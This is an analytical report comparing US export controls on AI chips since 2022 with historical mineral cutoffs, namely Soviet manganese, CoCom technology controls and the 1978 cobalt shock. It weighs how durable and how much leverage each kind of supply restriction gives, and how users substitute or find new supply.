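# What the history of mineral supply cutoffs shows about export controls on AI chips

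## Export controls on AI chips and how a supply chokepoint works

Export controls on AI chips are rules that the United States and some of its allies use to ban certain sales to China or require a licence for them. They cover the specialised chips that supply AI compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) and the machines and software used to make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since.

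The controls depend on chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that so few suppliers control that one government can cut others off. Governments have used chokepoints in minerals for far longer than in chips. The Soviet Union cut off manganese to the United States early in the Cold War, and China has restricted rare earths, gallium and other metals in several rounds since 2010. The older episodes have had time to play out, so they offer evidence on a restriction's durability, which is how long it keeps imposing a large cost after the target has begun to adapt. Four years of chip controls cannot yet settle that question. Durability is different from leverage, which is the cost a government can impose or threaten and the concessions it can win by doing so, because a cutoff can give a government a lot of leverage for a year and almost none by the fifth.

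### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a design, usually one of Nvidia's. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of each layer of the AI supply chain, puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at about 86%. Nvidia, an American company, designs chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which checks the circuit and turns it into patterns a factory can print. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a US-based arm of Germany's Siemens together hold 74% of the market for this software.

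The patterns then go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds the circuit on a disc of silicon by adding thin layers of material and etching each one into shape, dozens of times. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%, though that number comes from a 2021 study and predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

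Lithography determines how fine the circuit can be. A lithography machine projects the pattern for each layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon, and shorter wavelengths of light draw finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older generation. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. A factory without EUV can achieve some of the same fineness by exposing the same layer several times with DUV. Each extra pass takes time and spoils some chips, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

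A finished processor is of little use without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips connected to the processor by a very wide data path. It matters more with each generation because processors have improved faster than memory, and a processor can't work while it waits for data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both of South Korea, and the American firm Micron sell HBM in quantity.

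The last step is advanced packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC does about 90% of it. None of these steps has much spare capacity. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), chip manufacturers, packagers and memory makers were still struggling to keep up with demand in December 2026.

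American firms lead in chip design, EDA software and several kinds of factory equipment, but the foundry, the EUV machine, the packaging line and most of the HBM are in other countries. The US government extends its controls to them with an extraterritorial rule, which lets one country control goods made abroad because they contain its materials or rely on its technology. BIS's version is the foreign direct product rule. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item when its production involves certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS asserted authority over ASML's machines on that basis until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

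### The US controls, October 2022 to November 2026

BIS first had to define an advanced chip. The October 2022 rule, as Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise it, applied to a chip that met two conditions together. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it scored at least 4,800 on a measure that later rules named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

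The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step consists of two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies of its A100 and H100 chips with slower data links. In 2023 BIS tightened the rule and banned those too. Later thresholds also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that designers could not avoid the controls just by splitting the same computing power across smaller chips. In December 2024 BIS added HBM and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. By CSIS's count, it also added 264 Chinese companies to its Entity List of restricted buyers in 2024, compared with an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018, although many of the 2024 additions were for supplying Russia.

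In 2025 the United States and China began to bargain over the controls. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. During that spring's tariff fight, Washington restricted chip-design (EDA) software, then lifted the restriction in June and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in return for Chinese licences on rare earths. In late September BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries of companies on its restricted lists. China replied with broad rare-earth controls of its own, and after talks in Busan at the end of October both governments suspended their new measures for a year. CSIS argues that this bargaining has eroded the credibility of the whole control system, since allies now have reason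 to doubt that a control they join will last. That seems right but incomplete, because how long a chip control lasts also depends partly on what else Washington wants from Beijing at the time.

The largest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms on 13 January. BIS would judge applications case by case, and exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to US customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. A day later, Trump imposed a 25% import duty on chips of roughly this class. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains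 that chips made in Taiwan and sold to China under this policy would presumably incur the duty when they enter the United States on the way.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of Nvidia's best chip with that of the best chip China could legally buy. The change cut the ratio from 23.6 to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 thresholds. These figures are based on the peak performance of single chips and don't account for how many chips a buyer can get.

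The number of chips reaching China also depended on Beijing. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described actual shipments in July as negligible. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants to reduce dependence on US technology, had withheld approval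 for large-scale imports.

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a new BIS rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion (restricted goods reaching a banned buyer through smuggling or resale in a third country). It also restricts renting computing power from data centres abroad to Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. At that point, Nvidia could legally sell the H200 to China under licence but was not shipping it.

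### How concentration becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours as a leading example. Trade between a large country and a small one may benefit both, but the small one usually loses far more if the trade stops. The threat of stopping it therefore gives the large country influence, even if it never carries out the threat. In Akimitsu's summary of the argument, a large state can thus steer trade toward smaller partners and later exploit their dependence.

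In Hirschman's account, the difference between the two sides' losses is what matters, and the restricting side does lose something. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information-technology firms, 54% said they had lost business because of US licensing delays. By the same logic, a dependent country has a reason to refuse goods it could use, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 looks like an example.

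Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks for payments, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from connecting where others already connect. A state with legal authority over a hub can exclude a rival from it (the "chokepoint effect") and monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The chip controls rely mainly on exclusion, but licensing also gathers information, because exporters must identify their customers. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) reports that Chinese officials likewise used their early mineral licences to map where the metals went and which industries needed them. The same paper places China upstream in the technology supply chain, in minerals, and the United States downstream, in chips. It warns that China's use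 of its mineral weapon gives customers a reason to develop alternatives.

The usual measure of how few suppliers a market has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A market with one supplier scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for the main layers of the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

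| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| EDA software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
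| Use of frontier AI models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

The table's mineral rows count countries and its chip rows count firms, but for export controls the country matters more than the firm. In HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung answer to the same government and together hold about four-fifths of the market, so an index by country would be above 6,000. Direct authority over most HBM, EUV machines and most advanced packaging lies with the governments in Seoul, The Hague and Taipei, respectively, rather than Washington, whereas China's mineral refineries are mostly on its own soil.

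A high score does not prove that a seller has power over its buyers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a seller with a large share may still be unable to raise prices, for instance where new firms can enter easily or the buyer is powerful too. Akimitsu replies that each layer in the table is a narrow technical step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high index reflects a real bottleneck. This is a reasonable way to draw the boundaries, but it largely assumes that the steps are hard to replace, and industries often find out how replaceable an input is only after they lose it. The index also ignores how long a rival would need to rebuild a step, so one that would take three years and one that would take twenty can both score 8,100.

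According to Akimitsu's figures, China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. For every mineral with reported reserves, refining is the stage most concentrated by country and reserves are the least. Refining, the chemical separation and purification of mined ore, is concentrated because plants were built in one country. Other countries can build plants too if they accept the cost and the delay.

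### Price, physical loss and time

A cutoff can hurt a manufacturer by making an input expensive or unobtainable. How much a higher price hurts depends on the input's share of the product's total cost. If a unit of the product costs C to make and uses a quantity x of an input at price p, that share is px/C, and a small percentage rise in p raises C by that percentage times the share.

Suppose a product costs $1,000 to make, and one input accounts for $1 of that, or 0.1%. If the input's price rises tenfold, the product costs $1,009 to make, an increase of 0.9%. But if the maker cannot get the input and has no substitute, production stops and the whole product is lost. Akimitsu says the danger with gallium and the other minerals in computing hardware is likewise losing supply, and that their price hardly matters.

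When a material makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, the product's maker would pay ten or twenty times the old price for it without much complaint. These high prices reward anyone who can deliver the material, whether a new refinery or a smuggler.

AI chips differ from minerals in that they make up much of the cost of the data centres that use them. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre, and chips are the main expense in those servers. If controls make servers 50% more expensive for a Chinese company, the lifetime cost of its data centre rises by 30%. Chip controls can therefore do damage just by raising prices, even when determined buyers still get chips.

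Time matters as much as cost, because neither producers nor users can adjust much in the first months of a cutoff. Existing mines produce little more when the price rises. Akimitsu estimates that building a new mine takes four to five years even at a known deposit, and that it takes a decade or more to get from discovery to first output. New refineries are also hard to finance, because investors know that the dominant producer can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Governments therefore sometimes guarantee producers a minimum price, known as a price floor. Users can't switch materials quickly either, because they have designed their products and tested their production lines around a particular one.

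A supply restriction can lose most of its effect on price as users and other producers adapt. Suppose a restriction removes 20% of world supply. At first, users cut their purchases by 1% for every 10% rise in price, and other producers add nothing, so the price has to triple before demand falls to match the remaining supply. Five years later, users have redesigned their products and new plants have opened. Each 10% rise in price now brings savings and extra output that together equal 10% of the market, so a 20% rise is enough to offset the same restriction.

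In practice, users adjust less evenly than that. Stockpiles can ease the first months of a cutoff, which would otherwise be the worst. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China stocked up on restricted products before US controls took effect. Over longer periods, users more often cut their use of a material than abandon it. Engineers have long expected manufacturers to switch from copper to aluminium once copper costs three times as much as aluminium. Akimitsu reports that the price ratio has been above three and a half for most of the past five years, but the switch has not happened.

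Del Sozzo and colleagues are pessimistic about how long technology controls can last. Their main example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop the machines from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. One case is weak support for a forecast about chips. The ban's eventual failure also doesn't show how many years of advantage it gave Britain first, which is what a government would most want to know.

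### Five questions for every cutoff

Mineral and chip restrictions differ in scale, period and purpose, but the same five questions apply to each of them.

1. **How fast did users find relief?** The clock starts when supplies stop and ends when the shortage no longer limits production. Stockpiles count as relief, though only until they run out.
2. **How much did users substitute?** Substitution means replacing the restricted input with another material, product or design, or using less of it. A substitute that works at half the performance is still a cost.
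3. **What new supply appeared?** It matters who built it, how much public money it took, and whether it survived once the restricting country started selling cheaply again.
4. **How much leaked?** Diversion weakens a restriction without anyone having to invent or build anything.
5. **What did the restricting government gain or suffer politically?** Concessions go on one side of the account. Retaliation, lost customers and annoyed allies go on the other.

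If a country's factories keep running after a supply cutoff, its engineers may have found a substitute, or its traders may be buying the same goods through a neighbouring country. These are hard to tell apart in practice because early trade figures often look much the same in both cases. The difference matters a great deal for how long the workaround lasts. Better enforcement can close a smuggling route, but it can't remove engineers' knowledge of a working substitute.

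## The Soviet manganese cutoff and the Western technology embargo, from 1948

On 1 March 1948 the US Department of Commerce began to require an individual licence for every shipment to the Soviet Union and its satellites, even for goods that were plentiful at home. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had almost stopped selling manganese ore to the United States, whose steel industry depended on imported ore. American buyers replaced the Soviet ore within a year. The technology controls lasted until 1994, and it is still hard to say how much they achieved.

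### How the ore trade stopped

Washington's controls were weak at the start. The US Department of Commerce's *Memorandum Prepared in the Department of Commerce* (1948) concedes that officials lacked the budget and staff to stop other countries from re-exporting American goods to Eastern Europe. Britain and others also had trade agreements that let their firms sell the Soviet Union goods that Washington was withholding. According to the Truman Library's notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, March 26, 1948* (1948), Commerce Secretary Averell Harriman complained that Congress had wrecked his export-control division by underfunding it. He wanted trade with Russia on a quid pro quo basis and planned to ask Congress for import controls, which would affect Russian manganese and chrome. Officials in Washington were therefore already discussing the ore about nine months before Moscow stopped sending it.

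Manganese keeps steel that contains sulphur from tearing and cracking during hot rolling. Steelmakers added only 13 or 14 pounds per ton of steel, according to the US Tariff Commission's *Manganese* (1962). But the United States imported 90% of the manganese it needed, and the CIA's *Manganese in the Soviet Bloc* (1955) reported no known substitute in this role. Recycling offered little help, because most manganese disperses in use and cannot be recovered as metal.

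In 1948 the Soviet Union was the largest foreign supplier of manganese ore to the United States. Norwood Melcher of the US Bureau of Mines put its share at 34% of US imports, in a talk summarised in the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical, and Petroleum Engineers' *Manganese* (1952). The CIA recorded 387,000 metric tons that year and called it 25% of the US "import requirement". Both percentages can be right if the United States wanted more ore than it received. The table below combines the CIA's tonnages with estimates of total imports based on Melcher's 34% and the yearly increases he reported.

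| Year | Soviet ore to the US (metric tons) | All US ore imports (metric tons) | Soviet share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 387,000 | about 1,140,000 | 34% |
| 1949 | 74,000 | about 1,400,000 | 5% |
| 1950 | 59,000 | about 1,660,000 | 4% |

The Tariff Commission dates the embargo to the end of 1948, but deliveries continued into 1949, probably under older contracts. *American Industry Solves Problem*, an item in a Utah newspaper from about 1950, puts the Soviet share of manganese imports at about 15% in the first four months of 1949 and 1% in the same months of 1950. After 1950 Americans bought practically no Soviet manganese.

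Moscow's motive has to be inferred, and retaliation for the new export licences is a reasonable guess. It fits the timing, but so does the Berlin blockade, which began in June 1948. The CIA blamed rising tension between the blocs and described the cutoff as apparently a strategic move. A shortage at home is a weaker explanation, since the CIA estimated that by 1953 the Soviet bloc produced about 1.5 million tons more ore than it used. Moscow did not send the ore to other Western buyers either. Its exports outside the bloc fell from about 420,000 tons in 1948 to 51,000 in 1951, which the CIA attributed partly to the West's own trade restrictions.

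### How American buyers replaced it

India, the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and South Africa all shipped more ore to the United States in 1949. According to the table, US imports from outside the Soviet Union rose by about three-quarters that year and had more than doubled by 1950. Those three countries and Brazil then supplied about 85% of US imports. New mines take years to build, so most of the extra ore in 1949 must have come from mines already working or been diverted from other buyers. The CIA describes Western countries bidding against one another for the ore and pushing up the price.

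The worst shortage came two years later, and the cutoff was only one of its causes. The Korean War raised steel output from 1950, while the US government was also buying manganese for its stockpile. On 1 April 1951 the Defense Minerals Administration began to ration ore among American users. The price of Indian ore rose by about a third, from roughly $0.94 per unit (22.4 pounds of contained manganese) in early 1951 to $1.28 in August. If the Soviet Union had kept shipping ore at its 1948 rate, it would have supplied about a fifth of US imports in 1951. The cutoff therefore made the shortage worse, though it had not been enough to cause one in 1949 or 1950.

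Rail capacity limited the manganese supply more than mining did. Melcher reported that India's lines were run down after years of heavy use without repair, and that American firms had failed to persuade South Africa's railway authority to give the manganese mines more wagons. Steelmakers add manganese in the form of ferromanganese, an alloy that normally contained about 78% manganese. To stretch the ore they had, they made millions of tons of steel in 1951 with a poorer grade of the alloy. The steel was as good as before, but they had to handle more material and remove more carbon. This was the only real substitution of the episode, and although it saved ore, steelmakers still needed manganese.

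The higher price did little damage by itself. Ferromanganese rose from 8.26 cents a pound at the start of 1951 to 10.04 cents in late 1952, according to the Tariff Commission. Making a ton of steel took about 17 pounds, so the increase added roughly 30 cents to the cost. Steelmakers could easily pay that, and their willingness to pay helped bring new supply to market. World output of manganese ore grew from about 5 million short tons in 1949 to 12 million in 1953, although some of that growth was Soviet. By late 1954, Indian ore cost less than it had before the 1951 price rise.

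The US government spent heavily on new supply, with mixed results. The US Export-Import Bank helped Bethlehem Steel develop a manganese mine in Amapá, Brazil, which eventually produced more than 800,000 tons a year, nearly twice what the Soviet Union had sent the United States in 1948. But the mine opened only around 1955, after the shortage had ended, so it helped protect the United States only against a later cutoff.

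The government also tried to create a domestic industry by guaranteeing a price. From 1952 it paid $2.30 a unit for good American ore, nearly twice the highest market price quoted in 1951 and about three times the price in late 1954. The government spent $106 million on this programme and a separate one for low-grade ore, and bought roughly eight months' worth of US consumption. The census counted 367 establishments producing manganese ore in 1954. The purchases ended in 1959, and the Tariff Commission found four establishments still active in 1962. The Brazilian mine survived because its ore was rich and cheap to ship, whereas most American deposits were poor, underground and far from the steel mills.

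The Soviet cutoff never stopped a steel mill for long, but it was still expensive. By the end of 1961 the government had spent $671 million on manganese and owned 2.6 million tons more than its maximum target. Only part of that spending counts as a cost of the cutoff, because much of it was insurance against losing any foreign supplier in a war.

Soviet ore returned to Western markets late in 1952, when manganese was no longer especially scarce. European dealers offered it first, and in 1953 Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in the United States, approached American buyers directly. Moscow needed other exports to pay for imports because its grain exports fell sharply that year. Britain bought about 98,000 tons between December 1953 and May 1954, its first Soviet manganese since the Second World War. In January 1954 Moscow offered the United States 600,000 tons of ore in exchange for 20,000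 tons of surplus butter, but no deal followed. The CIA expected Soviet sales outside the bloc to reach 255,000 tons in 1954, about three-fifths of the 1948 level. In 1962 the Tariff Commission still did not expect the Soviet Union to become an American supplier again soon.

Chromium ore, used in stainless and other alloy steels and in heat-resistant furnace bricks, followed a similar course. Moscow cut its shipments along with those of manganese, and usually offered the two together when it returned to the market. In the early 1960s, NATO officials worried about too much Soviet chrome rather than too little. NATO's *Chromium* was written for a discussion of growing Soviet exports.

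The CIA concluded in 1955 that the manganese embargo had only a temporary effect and had apparently hurt the Soviet economy. That seems fair, since the embargo raised Western prices for a year or two, but Moscow gained no known concession, lost its biggest customer, and gave that customer a reason to finance competing mines. The CIA could not have known how the cutoff would have worked if Moscow had waited for the Korean War, when American buyers had far less slack.

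### CoCom and its lists

The United States could not deny the Soviet Union machinery that Soviet buyers could get in Europe. The CIA's *Significance of Western European Exports to the Soviet Bloc* (1949) estimated the effect of an embargo joined by all of Western Europe. It predicted that production would fall in many industries and that no Soviet-bloc industry could expand without imported bearings and the machines to make them. But it assumed perfect compliance without examining whether that was feasible, so its estimate was an upper bound on what an embargo could do.

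The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, tried to organise compliance with the embargo. It began in 1949, met in Paris, and eventually included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It was never a treaty organisation. Its members negotiated common lists of goods with military uses, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, and each government enforced the lists on its own firms.

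In February 1951 the State Department advised President Truman against a total embargo on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In a report now in the CIA's *Processing and Manufacturing* file, the department argued that the Soviet bloc was largely self-sufficient but had weak points, including precision tools, bearings, electronics and rubber. It thought controls on those goods could achieve most of what a full embargo could, while a full embargo would disrupt Western European economies and might push Poland and Czechoslovakia closer to Moscow. The department was already worried that leaks, particularly illegal trade and transshipment through West Germany, could greatly weaken the whole system of controls.

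The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a warning about the current controls on China. First, control lists grow, and longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect. Second, the Soviet Union got hold of key technologies despite the controls. Third, controls cause quarrels even among allies that share an enemy as threatening as the Soviet Union.

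They give several reasons why the lists grew. One is that a modern army draws on its country's whole economy, so officials who begin by restricting weapons soon consider restricting what goes into factories too. In 1976 a Pentagon study known as the Bucy Report argued that the West should protect the know-how for designing and making products more than the products themselves. This pushed controls further into civilian industry, because civilian and military production use the same know-how. The report even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

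American presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour. Carter and Reagan restricted exports over the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. CoCom allowed some of the goods they restricted, such as oil and gas exploration equipment. Firms complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it impossible to plan, and allies refused to let CoCom become a political instrument. Domestic politics also favoured restriction. Trucks from the Kama River plant, which was built with Western equipment, carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan, and after embarrassments like that no official wanted to be blamed for approving a sale. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still defending controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

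This argument is convincing about why lists grow, but less so about why allies defect. By Lind and Mastanduno's own account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow list, and discipline slipped during the détente of the 1970s, when governments, including the United States, were asking for thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles. Other members saw such exceptions and wanted their own. A shared list can become less effective because members make too many exceptions, as well as because it grows too long.

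### Espionage, smuggling and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1963 the KGB set up a branch, Directorate T, to obtain Western equipment and technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were doing this work around the world, including about sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. They placed people inside Western firms, bribed customs officials and created front companies. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some of this came from open publications, so tighter export controls could not have stopped all of it.

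Some Western companies knowingly sold to the Soviets. The best-known case came to light in 1987, when US intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers more advanced than any the country had made before. The new propellers were quieter, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. A US investigation traced them to a Leningrad shipyard that had computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms company. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, to which both Japan and Norway belonged.

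Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, also in breach of the rules. The French government's excuse was that its firms' machines were only "slightly above" the limit, that détente had been "in vogue" at the time, and that CoCom "did not work very well". Each breach made the next one easier to justify, because a company that obeyed the rules lost the sale to a foreign rival without protecting anyone. Any allied control has this weakness when several countries can supply the same thing. The manganese embargo had failed for a related reason, because India and the Gold Coast took no part in it and were glad to have the business.

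The case also shows how much a small leak can matter. A shipyard does not need thousands of milling machines to make better propellers, so a control on such machines has to be close to perfect to work. A control on something the target needs in bulk can still hurt even if some of it is smuggled in.

### How far CoCom held the Soviet Union back

The West stayed ahead in military technology for as long as CoCom existed. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably helped, but they think the West kept its lead mainly because the Soviet economy could not absorb, spread or commercialise the technology it obtained. Soviet managers had little to gain from risking a new process, and factories had weak links to the suppliers they would have needed. The historian Chris Miller adds that copying kept the Soviets behind, because Western technology had advanced by the time they had reproduced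 a plant.

Their best evidence comes from the economist Philip Hanson's account of the chemical industry. Soviet managers there had imported equipment and help from its exporters, but the imports left the industry dependent on more imports. An embargo can hardly explain that dependence, or why managers at one plant made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise.

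Yet Hanson also judged that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, because it delayed progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later used documents from a Directorate T defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because Mountain's lead for 1978 is shorter than the Pentagon's figure for the mid-1980s, after years of successful theft. The two may have measured different things, but neither is precise, and both came from a department that wanted strict controls.

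The later estimate also counts against Lind and Mastanduno's argument. If acquired technology halved the American lead in ten years, Soviet engineers were absorbing a good deal of it, and lack of access had been holding them back before. Part of the explanation is that the Soviet military had first claim on money, equipment and talented people, and innovated reasonably well. The failure to absorb technology was worst in civilian industry. CoCom may therefore have mattered a lot in the military sector, which was its target.

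The two explanations may also be harder to separate than either side acknowledges. A smuggled machine usually comes without the maker's engineers, a supply of spare parts or access to later models. So even an embargo that fails to keep technology out can make it harder to absorb.

CoCom probably widened the Soviet lag in electronics by some years, though nobody can say how many. The Soviet Union nevertheless remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. The lag lasted as long as it did partly because the Soviet economy was very poor at catching up, so similar controls may have less effect on a country with stronger industries of its own.

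## Cobalt and nickel: Zaire in 1978, Indonesia since 2014 and Congo since 2025

When Soviet manganese stopped arriving, American steelmakers had to find manganese somewhere else, because no other material could replace it. In 1978, how easily manufacturers could replace cobalt depended on what they made. Makers of radio magnets could switch to cheaper materials within a few years, while makers of jet engines went on to use more cobalt than before. Foreign buyers adapted to Indonesia's bans on nickel-ore exports, which began in 2014, by building smelters in the country. Since 2025, Congo has been trying to raise the price of cobalt by exporting less of it, with mixed results.

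### The 1978 cobalt shock

In May 1978 rebels based in Angola invaded Shaba, a province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) that supplied about 60% of the non-communist world's cobalt. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic and Critical Nonfuel Minerals* (1983), the producers' official price rose from about $7 a pound that month to $25 by February 1979. On the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, cobalt reached $50.

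Yet Zaire lost very little output. The fighting cut the railway through Angola to the sea, but cobalt, at $25 a pound or about $55,000 a tonne, was valuable enough to send by air. People still described the episode as a production failure for years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Strategic Materials* (1985), another study for Congress, referred to rebel "interruptions of cobalt production". The summary of the Budget Office's report did too, although the report's cobalt chapter found hardly any interruptions.

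The price rose so far partly because cobalt was already scarce. The world economy was booming, and in April, a month before the invasion, Zaire's American distributor had told customers that they would get only 70% of the previous year's supplies. Users then worsened the shortage by rushing to build up stocks. If every user went from holding two months' supply to holding four over half a year, purchases in that period would rise by a third, which would leave the same gap as losing more than half of Zaire's output. Panic buying can therefore cause a severe shortage even when the mines are working normally.

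The official price fell to $17 by the end of 1981 and $12.50 in early 1982. Later that year cobalt sold for $4 on the spot market, less than the official price before the invasion. A recession accounts for much of the fall. Supply also played a part, because cobalt is mostly a by-product of copper and nickel. Zaire and Zambia had reason to keep mining copper in a slump, to protect jobs and earn foreign currency, and that produced cobalt too.

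### Magnets changed quickly and jet engines slowly

The United States used about 13 million pounds of cobalt in 1981. The Budget Office's figures show how differently the main uses had developed.

| Use | Earlier share of US consumption | Share in the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | about a third | about a sixth |
| Chemicals, including paint driers and catalysts | about 30% | about 20% |
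| Cutting tools | more than 15% | less than 10% |
| High-temperature alloys, mostly for jet engines and other gas turbines | lower | 37% |

The price shock doesn't explain all of these changes. Paint makers had made most of their cuts in cobalt use before the mid-1970s, as oil-based paints became less common. Toolmakers used less cobalt mainly because the recession and lower oil prices hurt the machine-tool, mining and drilling industries.

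Magnets are the clearest case of substitution. Many magnets at the time were made of an alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt. When cobalt became expensive, electronics firms realised that ceramic magnets (ferrites), made mainly from iron oxide, were good enough for radios and other consumer goods. Ferrites are weaker, so a designer may need a bigger magnet, but a household radio has room for one. Some of the fall in American consumption, however, occurred because cobalt use moved to Japan, where the United States was buying more of its electronics.

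Jet-engine makers had much less reason to switch and a harder time doing it. Cobalt helps alloys stay strong at high temperatures and accounts for very little of an engine's cost, so engine makers could bear a large price rise. A replacement alloy also has to go through long tests to show whether a turbine blade will slowly stretch under heat and load, or crack after thousands of flights. Engineers then have to test it in an engine and satisfy the aviation authorities. The Budget Office reported in August 1983 that Pratt & Whitney, one of the main American engine makers, had proved cobalt-free alloys for critical parts only within the past year. By then, more than four years had passed since the invasion and cobalt was cheap again.

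The Office of Technology Assessment found the same problem with several metals. Industry could use few of the alternatives immediately, since some needed more testing and others were still in the laboratory. The office suggested that the government could pay to test substitutes in advance, so that manufacturers had them ready in an emergency. This seems sensible for uses like jet engines, where a new material takes time to prove safe as well as to invent. Advance testing would do little for makers of radio magnets, who found a substitute without help.

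The Budget Office warned that users had already made the easy savings in response to the price shock, which left them less room to adjust next time. A second cutoff would have involved fewer pounds of cobalt, and the government's stockpile would have lasted longer, but a larger share of the remaining demand would have come from users who couldn't switch. A fall in total consumption can therefore make a country look safer than its most exposed industry is.

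New supply and recycling also helped. Inco, the Canadian nickel company, took steps to double its cobalt output by recovering more from its ore, and Finland increased its refining capacity by half. Recycled scrap provided nearly 10% of supply. High prices made recycling more routine among toolmakers, and there were plans for an American plant to recover cobalt from used oil-refining catalysts.

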